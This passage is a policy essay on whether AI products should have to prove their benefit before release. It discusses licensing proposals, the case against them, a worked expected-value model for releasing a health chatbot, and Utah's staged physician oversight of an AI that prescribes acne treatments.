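Another argument for requiring proof before release is that it gives companies a reason to run trials. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who points out that we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can sell its product without a trial may have good reason not to run one, since an unfavourable result would hurt sales. Fines after release are a weaker incentive, because a rich company can budget for them.

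Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer shows that it deserves a licence. They add that acting late can hurt the people a regulator wants to protect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but report that many users were distressed to lose products they had come to depend on. If developers have to justify their products before release, regulators are less likely to have to restrict products that people already depend on.

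### Proof of what?

These proposals put the burden on developers or on the people who use their systems, but most do not ask for proof of benefit. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their futures. It finds the same seven flaws in all eight, including that accurate predictions need not lead to good decisions. It concludes that such software should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

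Tutt wants a federal agency modelled on the FDA. The agency would leave most algorithms alone, but could keep the most complex and dangerous ones off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe and effective. It could also approve an algorithm with conditions, such as limiting a self-driving system to motorways.

| Proposal | What someone must show | Does this include benefit? |
|---|---|---|
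| Tutt | The algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use | Only if "effective" refers to people's outcomes |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable | Not explicitly |
| Wang and colleagues | Using the software is not harmful | Partly, because the developer must address whether predictions lead to good decisions |
| Cen and Raghavan | The prediction is certain and individual enough to justify the harm it risks | No |

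Under Tutt's sample standard for software that screens job applicants, the favoured group must not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%. Software that picked applicants at random from a large pool would usually pass, so an agency could enforce the standard perfectly and still license a product that was useless to everyone.

### The case against

The most serious objection to requiring proof of benefit is that delay can kill people. If a system would prevent 100 deaths a year, 100 people die for each year it is delayed, and nobody can identify them. Regulators have reason to be too cautious, because they face public anger when they approve a harmful product but rarely hear from people harmed by the delay of a good one. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them.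 His result depends heavily on his estimate of how many drugs companies would otherwise have introduced, but a proof requirement could do more harm than good.

Sometimes nobody can obtain the proof before release. Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Even if the cars had no fatal accidents, they would have to drive about 265 million miles to meet it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 years. The developer could finish sooner only by putting thousands of unproven cars on public roads, which is much the same as releasing them.

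Proof also costs a small company more per customer. If a trial costs $2 million, a company with a million customers can recover the money by charging each of them $2 more, but one with 10,000 customers would have to charge each of them $200 more. Large companies might therefore welcome a rule that keeps out competitors. Malgieri and Pasquale count some leading AI developers' calls for licensing as a point in its favour, though a sceptic could reasonably count them as a point against it.

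Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest firms, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. This would help small companies, but as they concede, a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm. Germany's provisional listing is a better solution, because a small developer can earn money from its app while it runs the trial. Governments could also pay for trials of products that would help people but make little profit.

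Another objection is that adults may decide for themselves. Someone who discusses their troubles with a chatbot, knowing that nobody has shown it helps, is taking a risk with their own life. We let people buy self-help books and climb mountains on the same basis. This is a good argument for products that people choose freely and understand reasonably well. It does not apply to software used to screen job applicants or set prison sentences, because the applicants and defendants did not choose it. Choice also requires information. The parents who bought the 1937 medicine for their children could not have known that it contained antifreeze.

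Most technologies never had to be proven beneficial before release. Companies sold spreadsheets, search engines and mobile phones without running such trials, and an early trial of any of them might well have found no benefit, because people had not yet learned how to use them. Human recruiters have not had to prove that they benefit applicants either. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written by opponents of licensing, describes an "onslaught" of proposed rules that includes audits, impact statements and wider liability as well as licensing. A developer facing all of these might leave a bad human system in place.

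Recruiters deserve more scrutiny than they get. But the developer's system only has to do better than recruiters do, so if they are poor at their job, the test is easy to pass. Recruiters also have an advantage over a system used by many employers. Cen and Raghavan point out that human decision-makers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may appeal to another.

Licensing raises a free-speech problem too, especially in the United States. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, which regulates when and where people march without judging their message. The comparison suits facial recognition, their main example, but it is less convincing for a chatbot, because a regulator that demanded proof of benefit would have to judge the chatbot's advice.

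### When is it right to wait?

The case for waiting depends on how likely the product is to do harm and on what happens after release. Suppose a health service can give everyone a chatbot now that advises them whether to see a doctor, or can wait a year for the result of a trial. The chatbot will prevent 100 deaths a year if it works, but if it is harmful it will cause 300 by telling seriously ill people to stay at home. Let *p* be the chance that it is harmful.

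If the health service releases the chatbot now, the expected number of lives saved in the first year is

100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*.

If the service will learn the truth after a year in either case, and will withdraw a harmful chatbot at once, it should release the chatbot now if *p* is below 25%. In general, the threshold is *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the yearly benefit if the product works and *H* is the yearly harm if it does not.

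But the service may never find out whether the chatbot helps, because once everyone has it there is no comparison group, and the developer has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over ten years under three policies, excluding the few people in the trial.

| Chance that the chatbot is harmful | Release now, withdraw after a year if harmful | Wait a year, then release only if it works | Release now and never check |
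|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 974 | 882 | 920 |
| 10% | 870 | 810 | 600 |
| 25% | 675 | 675 | 0 |
| 40% | 480 | 540 | −600 |

With a 10% chance of harm, waiting leads to 60 more deaths than releasing the chatbot and checking it properly, but 210 fewer than releasing it and never checking. If nobody will check it, the health service should release the chatbot now only if the chance of harm is below about 3%. People who oppose requiring proof before release because delay causes deaths therefore have a strong reason to support a deadline for proof afterwards.

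Withdrawing a system may also do harm, as the Replika users found. If withdrawing the chatbot did as much damage as 100 deaths, because people had stopped using other sources of advice, the 25% threshold would fall to 20%.

A better option is to give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the population for the first year. With a 10% chance of harm, this saves an expected 840 lives over ten years, which is 30 more than waiting. It saves 30 fewer than an immediate full release, but it provides the comparison group that the health service needs in order to know whether to withdraw the chatbot.

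The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Developers tend to be optimistic about their own products. The German figures offer some outside guidance, since about a third of the provisional apps failed to prove a benefit, but an app can fail to do so without being harmful. How much is lost by waiting also depends on whose benefits count. Ong's definition excludes the employer's savings, so if interview software mainly saves employers money, little is lost by delaying it, and even a small chance of harming applicants justifies the delay.

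### Matching the burden to the stakes

One compromise is to require more evidence for software that could do more harm. A music recommender would need none, while software that decides who gets radiotherapy would need a trial that measured survival. Germany's stricter rule for class IIb apps follows this approach.

The stakes can be hard to judge. Dora, the voice assistant that calls patients after cataract surgery, is a Class 1 medical device in Britain, the lowest risk class, although it helps decide which patients see a clinician. Kaas and colleagues regard the legal requirements as a minimum that is not enough to make a system ethically acceptable. Harms that look trivial for each person can also add up. If a classroom monitor made each of a million pupils lose a few minutes of learning a week, the total loss would be large. Regulators should therefore consider how many people a system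 affects, whether they can refuse it, and whether anyone would notice the harm in time to reverse it.

General-purpose models need a different rule, because their developers cannot prove the benefit of uses they have not thought of. The burden of proof could fall on whoever sells the model for a particular purpose. A company that marketed a chatbot as a mathematics tutor would have to show that pupils learned more with it, even if another company had built the underlying model. This rule would not cover people who decide for themselves to use an ordinary chatbot as a tutor. Regulators could ask the developer to study such uses once they became common.

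In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) suggests that developers disclose the information behind their medical algorithms, and that hospitals and insurers keep evaluating the products in use, alongside the FDA. Hospitals and insurers see outcomes that developers cannot, and have some reason to avoid products that do not work. But the critics whom Marks cites would object that regulators often accept less evidence now and promise more scrutiny later. The later scrutiny needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

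The type of evidence also matters. A German draft regulation from 2025 would require app developers to report regularly on how much people use their apps, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. Insurers and developers both oppose it, arguing that it would add paperwork without producing useful information. Their objection is reasonable, because use and satisfaction are only proxies for benefit, and patients' reports of their health mean little without a comparison group. A smaller number of good trials would be more useful than these reports.

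### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began testing another compromise, in which oversight loosens as the AI treats more patients. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the state lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions, which the company says is a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

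This is a sensible way to begin because acne is rarely dangerous, patients ask for the service themselves, and the short list limits how much harm a bad prescription can do. In the first stage, the physician can also stop a mistake before it reaches the patient.

The number of cases is small, however. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200, there would be a 39% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500. For a mistake that affected 1 in 1,000, the chances would be only 10% and 39%. Even if the physician found no serious mistakes in 500 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that could stop someone's heart. A state that applied the scheme to riskier drugs should therefore make the first two stages longer.

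As with Dora, the reviews measure agreement with a doctor, not whether patients' skin improves more than it would have with an ordinary appointment or a cream from the pharmacy. To find out, Nolla could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to a doctor. Three months later, judges who did not know which patients had seen the doctor could compare photographs of their skin. Such a trial would be fairly cheap for a mild and common condition, and Utah could make the service's permission to continue depend on the result.
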